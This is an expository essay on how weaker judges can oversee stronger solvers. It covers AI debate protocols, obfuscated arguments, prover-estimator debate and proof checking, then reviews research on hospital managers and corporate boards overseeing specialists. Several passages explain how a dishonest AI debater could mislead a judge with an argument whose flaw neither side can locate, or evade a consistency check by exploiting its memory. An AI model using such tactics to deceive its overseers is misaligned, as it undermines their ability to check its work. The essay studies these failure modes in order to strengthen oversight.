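This works because *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any number in the range, so each question has only a 5% chance of hitting one of the program's errors, even if the program is wrong about *x* itself. The user never has to work out a remainder. The program has not changed and would still give 3 if asked about 100, but the user gets better results from it by asking better questions. This is a form of elicitation, since the program could already answer the questions needed to find the correct remainder.

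The method requires a known rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Here, the rule is that the remainder of a sum can be calculated from the remainders of the numbers added. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) lists other tasks with suitable rules, including multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials. Most expert work has no such rule; for example, nobody can calculate whether one patient needs surgery from a surgeon's verdicts on two patients chosen at random.

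The program's errors must also not depend on what the user actually wants to know. A program that remembered the conversation could subtract *r* from 100 + *r* to find that the user is asking about 100, then shift every reply about 100 + *r* by the same amount. All 15 votes would then agree on a wrong answer. Unlike a simple calculator, an AI model in a long conversation has such a memory. The user could guard against this by sending the two questions to separate copies that cannot communicate.

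Finally, the program must be right most of the time, and the user can test this without knowing any of the answers. Warmbrand describes two tests. In the first, the user picks two random numbers and checks whether the program's reply for their sum equals the sum of its replies for each number. A program that always answered 0 would pass, so the second test checks that the replies for a number and the next number differ by 1. A program that nearly always passes both tests must be right about most numbers.

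### Questioning one prover or two

A judge can also learn something by questioning a solver whose answers do not follow such a simple rule. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look the same to her, and a solver tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the solver can always tell, but if they are the same, the solver can only guess and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

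Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, and they call the person or program making the claim the prover. The judge tests an ability she lacks by making random choices that the prover cannot see. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved how much a judge can verify this way with a single prover of unlimited power. The judge can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is determining which player can force a win in certain board games on very large boards.

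Shamir's method rewrites the problem as algebra so the judge can test it at random points. This does not work when some steps depend on human judgement. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which does not require algebra. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle the same range of problems by listening to two debaters with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides.

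For example, one debater reports the result of a computation with a million steps, and a second debater disputes it. The first debater states what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and the second debater picks a half that does. The first debater then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it herself.

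*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a weak checker might correct a strong solver on a large software change. A reviewing model points to a function that returns a wrong value. The model that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the live system uses. A person can look this up without understanding the rest of the code.

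All this assumes that the honest debater can find the mistake. In the 2018 theorem it always can, because both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters must write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For the software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

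### Flaws that neither side can find

If the debaters cannot write out the whole argument, they have to choose which parts to examine, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Beth Barnes found out how in experiments at OpenAI, which she and Christiano described in 2020. People debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

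The researchers found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters, for example, used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let an opponent ask the debater's teammate what the word meant, and the teammate could see only what the debater had said up to that point.

But the researchers could not stop a dishonest debater from winning with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake could point to it.

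Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know this is false. To show which range contains a factor, the honest debater would have to find one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

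A dishonest debater can build such arguments deliberately. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle, and asserts "*A* is true" and "if *A* is true, then *F* is true". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one.

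The judge cannot reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competing experts can lead a board to the right decision, assuming that someone can prove the board is about to make a mistake. In Barnes's debates, however, the honest expert knew there was a mistake but could not show the judge where it was. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite several flaws.

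### Estimating where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, prover-estimator debate, gives the opponent an easier job. Instead of finding the flaw, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the case for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for which subclaims are true.
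3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim, until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only for getting its direction right.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. If the estimator assigns each subclaim an equal chance of being the false one, it can reject the prover's answer while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims, the next estimate is off by about 1 point, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

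The estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low score on average, using not much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can be sure of a good score only if it knows whether each of its subclaims is true and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fairly small number.

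For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 100. If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer. This is cautious, but it makes the protocol less useful.

The protocol also needs each claim to have only a few parts. Under the paper's bound, going from three subclaims to four multiplies the estimator's work by about 11. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may still get some wrong. In training, though, developers would use the scores to adjust both models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover will answer nearly every question correctly if the conditions nearly always hold and training settles where neither model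 can gain much by changing its strategy. A judge who can assess only small claims would then have corrected a much more capable model.

Three of the paper's co-authors found and corrected a mistake in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability. Irving, another co-author, said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. Irving thinks that any method in which AI models help to supervise other models could run into such arguments once people can no longer judge the work reliably. None of the methods in use comes with a proof that it will work at that point, even in a simplified setting. Experiments with current models can't settle whether the methods will work either, because the models' back-and-forth arguments break down after a few turns. Brown-Cohen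 and colleagues add that future protocols will have to deal with judges who make systematic errors and debaters who hide information in their choice of subclaims.

### Machine-checked proofs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use their protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence, and supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that reads proofs written in a formal language. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel could not have found the proof, but it will catch any flawed step, however long the proof is, because the prover has to write out every step.

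In 2026, proof-checking software let people check AI-generated mathematics that might have taken them months to understand. One example is a result about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* × log *n* operations for *n* samples. In November, OpenAI published a proof that, in the usual theoretical model, the minimum is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the Lean proof within a day. The rebuild took about four hours on an Apple computer and revealed no unfinished steps or added assumptions. The software also rejected a version of the theorem that Ikesan had deliberately altered. Ikesan did not need to follow the 41-page paper to run these checks.

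Even specialists rely on the software. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI-generated proof that builds on Yuen's own 2016 work. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because a Lean version reportedly existed, but expected to need some time to digest it.

Formal checking can even be faster than solving the problem informally. In *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, Strub (2026) checks a list of the corners of a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The list can come from an untrusted program. Strub's checker, proved correct in another proof assistant, Rocq, typically certifies the list 1.5 to more than 5 times as fast as a leading program can compute it.

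A rejection corrects a solver only if it leads the solver to do better work. A user who asks a model for 1,000 proofs and keeps the one that Lean accepts is only selecting. But Lean also reports which line failed, and if the model uses this report to repair its proof, Lean has corrected it. Developers can also train the model to produce proofs that pass. Irving expects theoretical research to be easier to automate than experimental work because proofs provide a clear reward.

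People can benefit from rejection too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Lean for "refusing to buy" Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of their proof.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its users think it means. People still have to check that, but they no longer have to check every step of the proof, as Spencer explains in *ai solves 50 year old maths problem*. Maier compared the formal statements about the Fourier transform with the paper and found that they matched, although the Lean version left out the paper's result about multiplying polynomials.

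A small change in the wording of a statement can matter a great deal. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts describes a conjecture about how many edges someone must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another. The conjecture is that a single polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions bounds this number for every polyhedron. OpenAI disproved it in November 2026 with a proof that Lean accepted. But if the statement is changed to "for every polyhedron there is such a polynomial", it becomes trivially true, because each polyhedron can have its own polynomial. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and a careless reader might think the conjecture had been proved. Noticing the difference takes some mathematics, but far less than disproving the original did.

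## Studies of managers who oversee specialists

Organisations appoint managers to oversee specialists such as surgeons and finance directors, whose work software can't check the way it checks a proof. Hospitals have debated for decades whether their managers should be doctors. Doctors used to run most hospitals in Britain and the United States, but they no longer do. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) cites a 2009 count in which physicians led only 235 of 6,500 American hospitals.

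### The case for bosses who know the work

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, is the main proponent of the theory of expert leadership, that organisations do better when their leaders know the core business deeply. Such leaders are supposed to have an intuitive grasp of the work that helps them set strategy. They also have credibility with the specialists, which may help them attract good ones. An article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership reports that Toby Cosgrove, a surgeon who ran the Cleveland Clinic, thinks physicians in charge are more likely to tolerate ideas that sound crazy, such as the first coronary bypass, which a surgeon at the clinic performed in the late 1960s. A boss with no medical training might struggle to tell an idea like that from a merely dangerous one.

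Goodall took the top 100 American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart disease) from the 2009 ratings by the magazine *US News & World Report*, and traced all 300 chief executives. Physicians held 51 of the posts in cancer, 34 in digestive disorders and 37 in heart disease. Their hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher than the others on a 100-point index. In cancer, physician-led hospitals averaged 31.6 and the others 23.6. In a magazine article on the study, Goodall puts the scores of physician-run hospitals about 25% above those of the average hospital.

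Goodall acknowledges that this is a correlation at one point in time. The best hospitals may seek out physicians, or may attract ambitious ones. About a third of the index also depends largely on a survey of doctors' opinions, and doctors may favor hospitals run by other doctors. The sample contains only highly ranked hospitals, so it provides little evidence about ordinary ones.

Goodall's other studies establish the order of events more clearly. In 2009 she reported that the research of British universities improved, on average, after they appointed an accomplished scholar as their head. But a university that has decided to concentrate on research might both hire a scholar and spend more on laboratories, so the scholar may not have caused the improvement. Two years later, with Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, she published a study of 15,000 professional basketball games, in which former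 star players made the best coaches. This shows that expertise is useful to a coach, but a former star may well know more about basketball than the players do, so the study doesn't show what a coach can do for players who know more.

Specialists seem to like bosses who understand their work. In 2017 Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Oswald used surveys of American and British employees and found that the boss's technical competence predicted job satisfaction more strongly than any other feature they measured. When a worker stayed in the same job and the supervisor's competence rose, satisfaction tended to rise too. In most of these data the workers rated their own bosses, so contented workers may have given kinder ratings.

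Specialists can be more satisfied without serving the principal's aims better. In Germany, state health ministers decide how much hospitals can expand, and Pilny and Roesel (2020) compared ministers who had trained as doctors with those who had not. Under ministers who were doctors, hospitals gained capacity and funding and hired more physicians, but treated few extra patients. Productivity growth slowed substantially, while hospital doctors' job satisfaction tended to rise. Pilny and Roesel conclude that the medical profession was the main beneficiary. A boss from the same profession may understand the agents better but also share their interests.

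*Physicians as leaders* (Thoebes, Porter and Peck, 2023) reviewed the American research published since Goodall's hospital study. Twelve of the initial 3,537 studies met its criteria. Several of these linked physicians' knowledge and experience to how they led or to health outcomes, but the strength of the link varied.

### Chile's hospital reform

In 2003, after a scandal over illegal payments to officials, Chile's Congress changed how the state appoints its senior managers. Until then, the head of the regional health service usually picked a public hospital's chief executive at will. Under the new system, the civil service advertises the post and an outside firm grades the applicants. A committee then interviews the best of them and names three finalists, and the health service head chooses one. Pay for the post also rose about 25%. The first hospital adopted the system in 2005, and 88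 of the 182 public hospitals had done so by 2019.

Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, measured the reform's effect on deaths with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at hospitals that adopted the reform with the change over the same period at hospitals that had not. Suppose deaths per 100 patients fell from 2.6 to 2.3 at an adopting hospital and from 2.5 to 2.4 at the others. The estimated effect would be 0.3 minus 0.1, or 0.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The method assumes that death rates in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the reform. This assumption is more believable because the rates had followed similar paths over the previous 18 months.

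The reform cut the hospital death rate by about 8% over three years, from roughly 2.58 deaths per 100 patients to 2.37. Healthier patients do not seem to explain the drop, because Chileans with public insurance cannot choose their public hospital and the hospital cannot legally turn them away. Deaths at home, deaths in neighbouring hospitals and emergency readmissions did not rise. Changes of chief executive before the reform had made no difference, so turnover alone does not explain the improvement.

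In 2004, 99% of the chief executives were doctors. No law required this, but many doctors thought that nobody else could do the job. One doctor who ran a hospital told a civil service survey that medical staff could silence an outsider by saying "You don't understand this, you can't comment". The new system brought in many more people who had studied management, some of whom were also doctors.

| Chief executive | Share just before the reform | Change due to the reform | Estimated fall in deaths where such a person took charge |
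|---|---|---|---|
| No management training (nearly all doctors) | 72% | −36 points | 3%, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Doctor with management training | 20% | +15 points | 9% |
| Not a doctor, with management training | 8% | +21 points | 8% |

These figures imply that about three in four chief executives were still doctors during the first three years. By 2019 the share at the reformed hospitals had fallen to 53%. The study is therefore not a simple comparison of doctors with outsiders, but it does include a large group of chief executives who had never trained in medicine. Deaths fell about as much under them as under doctors who had also studied management. The estimates are imprecise, and either group could be ahead by several percentage points. Still, the result is evidence against the view that a hospital's chief executive has to be a doctor.

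The study also does not show that a management course makes someone a better chief executive, since more capable people may be more likely to take one. An earlier version of the paper, Muñoz and Otero (2024), found that doctors with management training became more common only at hospitals that adopted the reform late. Chile's first postgraduate courses in health management opened after the law passed, around the time the reform took effect. Some doctors probably went back to study because the job now called for it.

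The earlier version also gives the best clues to what the new chief executives did. Three years after the reform, each operating room was usable for about 10 hours a day, up from 8.6. Those hours include cleaning and preparation, and increasing them is largely a matter of scheduling staff, equipment and recovery beds. Turnover fell by about 8% among doctors, a rough estimate, and did not change among other staff. Doctors' pay did not change, and Muñoz and Otero suspect, from conversations with managers and doctors, that the new chief executives offered perks such as flexible schedules. The published article reports the finding on doctors' turnover but not the one on operating rooms.

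A chief executive can do all of this without judging any medical decisions. Longer operating hours remove an obstacle, which is one of the remedies Mager and Pipe recommend when a worker's skill is not the problem. If the same surgeons then treat people sooner and fewer die, the chief executive has corrected their work, whereas persuading doctors to stay only changes who works there. Muñoz and Otero do not estimate how much each change contributed to the fall in deaths. A chief executive with a management degree may also know more than the doctors about budgets and rosters, and on those tasks the agent would not be the one who knows more.

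At the level above, where the government oversaw the chief executives, the improvement came from replacing them. In 13 hospitals, the same chief executive stayed in charge through the change of system, with higher pay and a penalty for missing targets. Deaths in those hospitals did not fall measurably. A later pay rise of about 15% for chief executives who were doctors had no visible effect on results either. Thirteen hospitals are too few to rule out a modest effect, but nothing suggests that the government got better work out of the people it already had. The targets were also too easy to test incentives well, since about 70% of the scores avoided any penalty and the usual penalty for the rest was 1.5% of a year's pay.

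Chile made a similar change to the way public schools choose their principals. Muñoz and Prem (2024) found in *Managers’ Productivity and Recruitment in the Public Sector* that schools then appointed more effective principals and that students did better.

### England, and a survey of nine countries

The evidence from English hospitals is less encouraging. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, collected data on 469 chief executives of public hospitals from 2000 to 2013. Nearly a quarter had a clinical background, mostly in nursing and related professions, and only 7% were doctors.

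The study focuses on 95 chief executives who each ran two hospitals in succession, spending at least two years at each. If chief executives have a lasting effect, those whose first hospital did better than expected should tend to do well at the second. Those who earned more than expected in one post also did so in the next, but clinical results at the first hospital, such as deaths after heart attacks and strokes, did not predict results at the second.

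Standard statistical tests seemed to show large differences between chief executives. Janke and colleagues then randomly reassigned the chief executives to hospitals 100 times, and the tests showed equally large differences among these imaginary pairings. The apparent effect of good leadership mostly reflected a few good years at a particular hospital. Muñoz and Otero use a similar test to argue that individual chief executives matter in Chile. They support it with other checks, but the comparison of hospitals before and after the reform is better evidence.

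Janke and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of an effect. English chief executives stayed in a post for less than four years on average, which may be too short to change an organisation with 4,500 employees. They may also have spent that time trying to meet political targets. And a hospital consists of many separate operations run by highly trained people who are hard to monitor, so a chief executive may have little influence over any of them. This last explanation would apply equally to a chief executive who was a doctor.

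Janke and colleagues found one hint in favour of expert leadership: teaching hospitals had better clinical results under chief executives with a clinical background. This may be due to chance, because the study examined 80 combinations of personal background, hospital type and outcome. Seven were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four.

The English and Chilean results do not necessarily conflict. The English study tests whether some chief executives are consistently better than others, while the Chilean study examines a large change in the kind of person appointed. In the reformed Chilean hospitals, the share of chief executives with management training rose from 28% to about 64%. In the English sample, about a quarter had a postgraduate management qualification.

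The effect of management may be easier to see further down the hierarchy. For *Healthy Business?*, Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 hospitals in nine countries. They interviewed managers of cardiology or orthopaedics departments, many of them senior nurses, and scored 20 management practices from 1 to 5. On performance tracking, for example, an interviewer might ask what data a visitor would see on the ward. A hospital scored 1 if it tracked performance haphazardly, and 5 if it did so continuously and showed the results to all staff. The managers did not know their answers were being scored, and the interviewers did not know how well the hospital performed.

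Among the 478 hospitals with data on heart-attack deaths, better-managed ones had lower death rates. A hospital with a management score one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six others) had a death rate about 0.2 standard deviations lower. Management scores were also higher where more of the managers had a business qualification, even after Bloom and colleagues adjusted for the share with a clinical degree.

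Bloom and colleagues examined this link by measuring the driving time from each hospital to nearby universities. An extra hour's drive to a university that taught both medicine and business was associated with a heart-attack death rate 0.39 standard deviations higher. Distance to a university that taught only one of the two had no clear association with the death rate. Bloom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that hospitals benefit from people who combine the two kinds of knowledge. The Chilean results support that idea less, since managers without medical training did about as well as those trained in both fields. Bloom and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations. Places with such universities may have better hospitals for other reasons, although the pattern held after they adjusted for local income, education and population density.

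### Teaching, assigning and changing the staff

Of the ways a better manager can raise output, teaching seems to require the most expertise. Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton (2015) studied a large company whose employees did computer-based service work. Replacing a boss from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. Much of the benefit seems to have come from teaching, because workers kept some of it after they moved to another boss. But the work was fairly routine, so a boss could easily know more about it than a new employee.

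Bridgewater, Kahn and Goodall studied British football teams and their managers from 1994 to 2007. In the Premier League, managers who had played at a high level made more difference to less skilled teams, presumably because those players had more to learn from them. Managers with long managing experience made more difference to the most talented teams. The researchers suggest that much of managing star players is handling egos. If that is right, a boss's own skill at the work matters less as the agents get better at it, and skill at managing matters more.

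Managers can also help people without teaching them anything, by moving them to jobs that suit them better. Virginia Minni studied the personnel records of a multinational company with more than 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers in about 100 countries. She defined good managers as those who were promoted unusually fast, and used the company's rotation of managers between teams to study their effect. After a good manager arrived, more team members moved to other jobs in the company, both sideways and upwards. Their careers and productivity improved, and the gains lasted after the manager had left.

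Moving an analyst from pricing to forecasting counts as correction, but the manager doesn't need to be good at either. The manager needs to notice which tasks the analyst does well, and may be able to tell from results, from colleagues' opinions or by asking. This has limits when nobody outside the specialty can recognise good work. The managers Minni studied had also often come up through the same company, so they were not laypeople.

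Sometimes a better manager raises an office's productivity mainly because workers leave. Alessandra Fenizia's 2022 study followed managers who rotated between offices of Italy's social security agency, where staff process claims for pensions and benefits. The agency counts the claims, so output is unusually easy to measure. When an office got a manager one standard deviation better than the last one, its productivity rose by about 10%. Most of this gain came from older workers retiring after the new manager took over, while the office handled a similar amount of work with fewer people. Fenizia could distinguish this from better work by the same staff because the agency's data recorded each office's output and staffing.

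### Chief executives and their specialist executives

A company's chief executive faces the same problem with the heads of finance, law and technology. Maria Guadalupe, Hongyi Li and Julie Wulf (2014), in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, found that the typical chief executive of a large American company had about five direct reports in the mid-1980s and about ten two decades later. Most of the added positions went to heads of a function, such as the chief financial officer, rather than to general managers of whole divisions. The specialist organisation that Drucker described had extended to top management, and a chief executive who had come up through marketing might now oversee half a dozen experts in other fields.

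The number of direct reports does not show whether the chief executive improves their work. Guadalupe and her co-authors attribute the change mainly to companies' investment in information technology and to how diversified their businesses were. A chief executive with more functional heads may coordinate them better, for example by making the finance and technology chiefs agree on a budget, but still be unable to tell whether either is doing the job well.

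Research on finance chiefs is a little more relevant. In 2011 Angela Gore, Steve Matsunaga and Eric Yeung reported that companies relied less on incentive pay for the chief financial officer when the chief executive had financial expertise or the board had a finance committee. This fits the economic theory that a principal who cannot judge the work directly has more reason to pay for results. The study shows how companies respond to the expertise gap, but not whether incentive pay made finance chiefs better.

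Cláudia Custódio and Daniel Metzger found in 2014 that companies held less cash and more debt when their chief executives had a career in finance. This doesn't show whether those chief executives got better advice from their finance chiefs or just overruled them more often. Muñoz and Otero contrast their own findings with a study of American and Danish companies by Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire, in which managers with business degrees reduced employees' wages but did not improve performance.

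These studies offer only thin evidence on whether a generalist chief executive can get better work out of a finance or technology chief. They record reporting lines, pay and company policy, and none follows the same functional head under bosses with different backgrounds. They barely cover technology chiefs. Company profits are a poor measure of one executive's performance because they reflect the work of so many people.

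### Separating the boss's expertise from everything else

When managers rotate between offices, researchers can separate a manager's effect from the office's, provided that better managers do not systematically move to offices that are already improving. But rotation does not separate the effect of a manager's expertise from the effects of other qualities that come with it. A doctor who is a good chief executive may be good at the job because of medical knowledge, ambition or years spent running a department. An employer could learn more by choosing at random between qualified candidates with and without the specialists' training, but none of these studies used such an experiment.

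To separate the effect of a manager correcting specialists from the effect of changes in staff, researchers would have to follow the same specialists through a change of boss. In a hospital, they would compare the results of each doctor who stayed throughout, before and after a new chief executive arrived. The Chilean study measures deaths for whole hospitals, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

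These studies also measure the expertise gap crudely, usually by whether the boss has a medical degree. A cardiologist who runs a hospital knows much less about anaesthesia or brain surgery than the people who practise them, so even bosses with medical degrees spend much of their time overseeing specialists who know more than they do.

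## Studies of lay boards and elected leaders who oversee professionals

A board of directors is further from the work than a chief executive. Its members meet about once a month, often have other jobs, and get most of their information from the managers they oversee. Hospital boards, school boards and elected governments are in the same position, and many of their members have no training in the work.

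### What directors do in meetings

Board meetings are private, so researchers usually infer what happens in them from how the company later behaves. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) instead uses a year of uncensored minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies, most of them wholly owned by the state. The minutes cover 402 meetings of boards and their committees and record what each person said.

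The directors mostly listened and agreed, and managers almost never gave them more than one option. The directors asked for further information on 8% of the issues they discussed and took some initiative on 8.1%. They voted wholly or partly against the chief executive in 2.5% of decisions, and in only 1% of decisions on business matters. But a meeting covers several issues, and the directors did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings.

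Two of the companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement plans. One board asked about the cost, received a single figure without the assumptions behind it, and approved the plan almost immediately. The other received a detailed breakdown but still asked which employees would qualify and what kind of staff the company would hire to replace them. It approved the plan at the next meeting, after getting answers. The second board understood the plan better, but nothing in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's account suggests that the plan improved. A question corrects a chief executive only if it leads to better work, for example if the chief executive discovers a forgotten cost while preparing the answer.

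A veto can force a change more directly. Two boards thought the annual budget was far too large. One refused to approve it and demanded a new budget with large cuts, some of which the directors specified. In the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board gave way. We can't tell from the minutes whether the smaller budget was better for the first company, and so whether the board had corrected its chief executive. In a third company, after a director questioned the policy on company cars, the board spent two meetings studying what other firms did and then wrote a new policy, which may have been better, but the directors had done the work themselves.

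The directors were most active on audits, contracts and staff, where general business experience is useful. On larger questions they often had formal but not real authority. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new partner and then told the board, which later approved the legal papers.

Minutes leave out private conversations, and a chief executive may quietly drop a plan that the directors would reject, so the boards may have had more influence than their votes suggest. These directors also earned at most $350 a meeting and kept or lost their seats regardless of the company's results, so directors with more at stake might ask more questions.

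### How often boards dismiss chief executives, and how accurately

Fortune 500 companies fire about 2% of their chief executives each year, according to figures the finance professor Lucian Taylor gave in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). To judge whether this is too few, Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, built a model of a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is. The model matches the observed rate only if boards act as though each dismissal costs shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this apparent cost to entrenchment, meaning that boards keep chief executives whom shareholders would rather see go. Ending entrenchment would raise shareholder value by an estimated 3% if nothing else changed, but a company may need to offer a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive.

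Counts of dismissals miss many forced departures. Four of the eleven Israeli companies changed their chief executive during the year or were about to, and at least two of those departures looked voluntary but were not. One chief executive was good at launching projects but bad at daily operations, and stopped reporting the operating figures to the board when they became too poor. Several directors made it clear that the chief executive should leave. The chief executive found another job, and the company publicly thanked its departing head for a significant contribution.

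Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoid having to decide who was fired. They assume that chief executives with excellent results leave only for unrelated reasons, such as age, and that any higher rate of departure among the others is due to worse results. If *q* is the yearly chance of leaving after excellent results and *p* the chance after poor ones, the chance of a departure caused by poor results is

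(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10% and *p* at 19%, for example, it is 10%. Dividing by 1 − *q* allows for people who would have left that year anyway. By this method, poor results cause between 38% and 55% of all departures, about twice the share that earlier studies counted as forced. Some of these chief executives resigned without pressure from the board, so the figure overstates how often boards act.

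Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards are slow to learn. Departures depend only on the last three or four years of results. Even after a chief executive's first ten years, new results affect the board's opinion about as much as they did at the start. Either boards never work out how good their chief executives are, or the fit between the person and the company keeps changing.

Researchers disagree about whether boards also punish bad luck. In *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan (2015) studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009. Chief executives were twice as likely to lose their jobs when their whole industry was at the 10th percentile of performance as when it was at the 90th, although they could hardly be responsible for how the industry did. In *Luck and CEO Turnover*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and two co-authors reply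 that this result appears only with a particular combination of statistical choices. One is relying on press reports of who was fired, and reporters may assume that anyone who leaves in a bad year was forced out. Using data on almost all departures from listed American companies since 1990, Fee and his colleagues found that boards respond to how a company does relative to its industry, a comparison they can make without understanding how the company is run.

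Close monitoring seems to make dismissals more accurate. *Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2011) followed 473 companies in former communist countries, all financed by private equity funds. Their boards collected both figures and impressions of the chief executive's ability, and did not dismiss people for bad luck or for reasonable decisions that turned out badly. When changes in the law let boards dismiss a chief executive without shareholders' approval, these impressions had twice as much influence on dismissals. Companies improved a great deal after firing incompetent chief executives. This is good evidence that replacement works, but these boards were not typical lay overseers, because they included large investors who watched the company closely.

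A board that dismisses people readily may find it harder to correct them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) presents a theoretical model of a chief executive who cannot solve a problem alone and could ask the board for help. Asking suggests a lack of ability, which raises the risk of dismissal. Shareholders therefore do best with a friendly board, one that sometimes keeps a chief executive even when a better one is available. If the chief executive can privately consult an AI system instead, the board hears about fewer problems. In the model, shareholders respond by choosing an even friendlier board to restore communication.

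### Whether expert directors do better

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers compare boards that understood finance with boards that did not. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) collected the biographies of 593 members of the supervisory boards that appoint and oversee the executives of Germany's 29 largest banks. They gave each member a point for each of 14 features, such as a business degree or a past job in trading.

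At private banks, 37% of the board members who represented the owners had worked in a bank, compared with 14% at state-owned banks, where politicians and officials held many of the seats. The shares with experience of American financial markets were 21% and 3%. Adjusted for size, the state-owned banks' losses in the crisis were about three times those of the private banks, and losses were generally larger where the board had less financial experience.

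To test whether the boards' inexperience caused the losses, Hau and Thum used the number of political appointees on each board as a source of differences in competence. The test works only if political appointees affect losses through their lack of financial knowledge and in no other way. But they may also push a bank to lend for political reasons, so the test is not conclusive.

If expert boards did prevent losses, they may have done so by restraining risky executives or by appointing better ones, which would not require correcting anyone. Hau and Thum consider both explanations and mention anecdotal evidence that supervisory boards rarely examine the executives' investment strategy. This evidence makes better appointments the more likely explanation.

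Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, list later studies from many countries. Most found that banks with more expert boards performed better, though a study of Indian banks found no clear benefit from directors' education and a Chinese study found that directors' education was associated with worse performance. Hau and colleagues accept that these correlations are not direct evidence of causation. Germany has required bank boards to have the necessary expertise since 2009, but when Hau and colleagues repeated the original survey in 2023, most boards' scores had risen only slightly.

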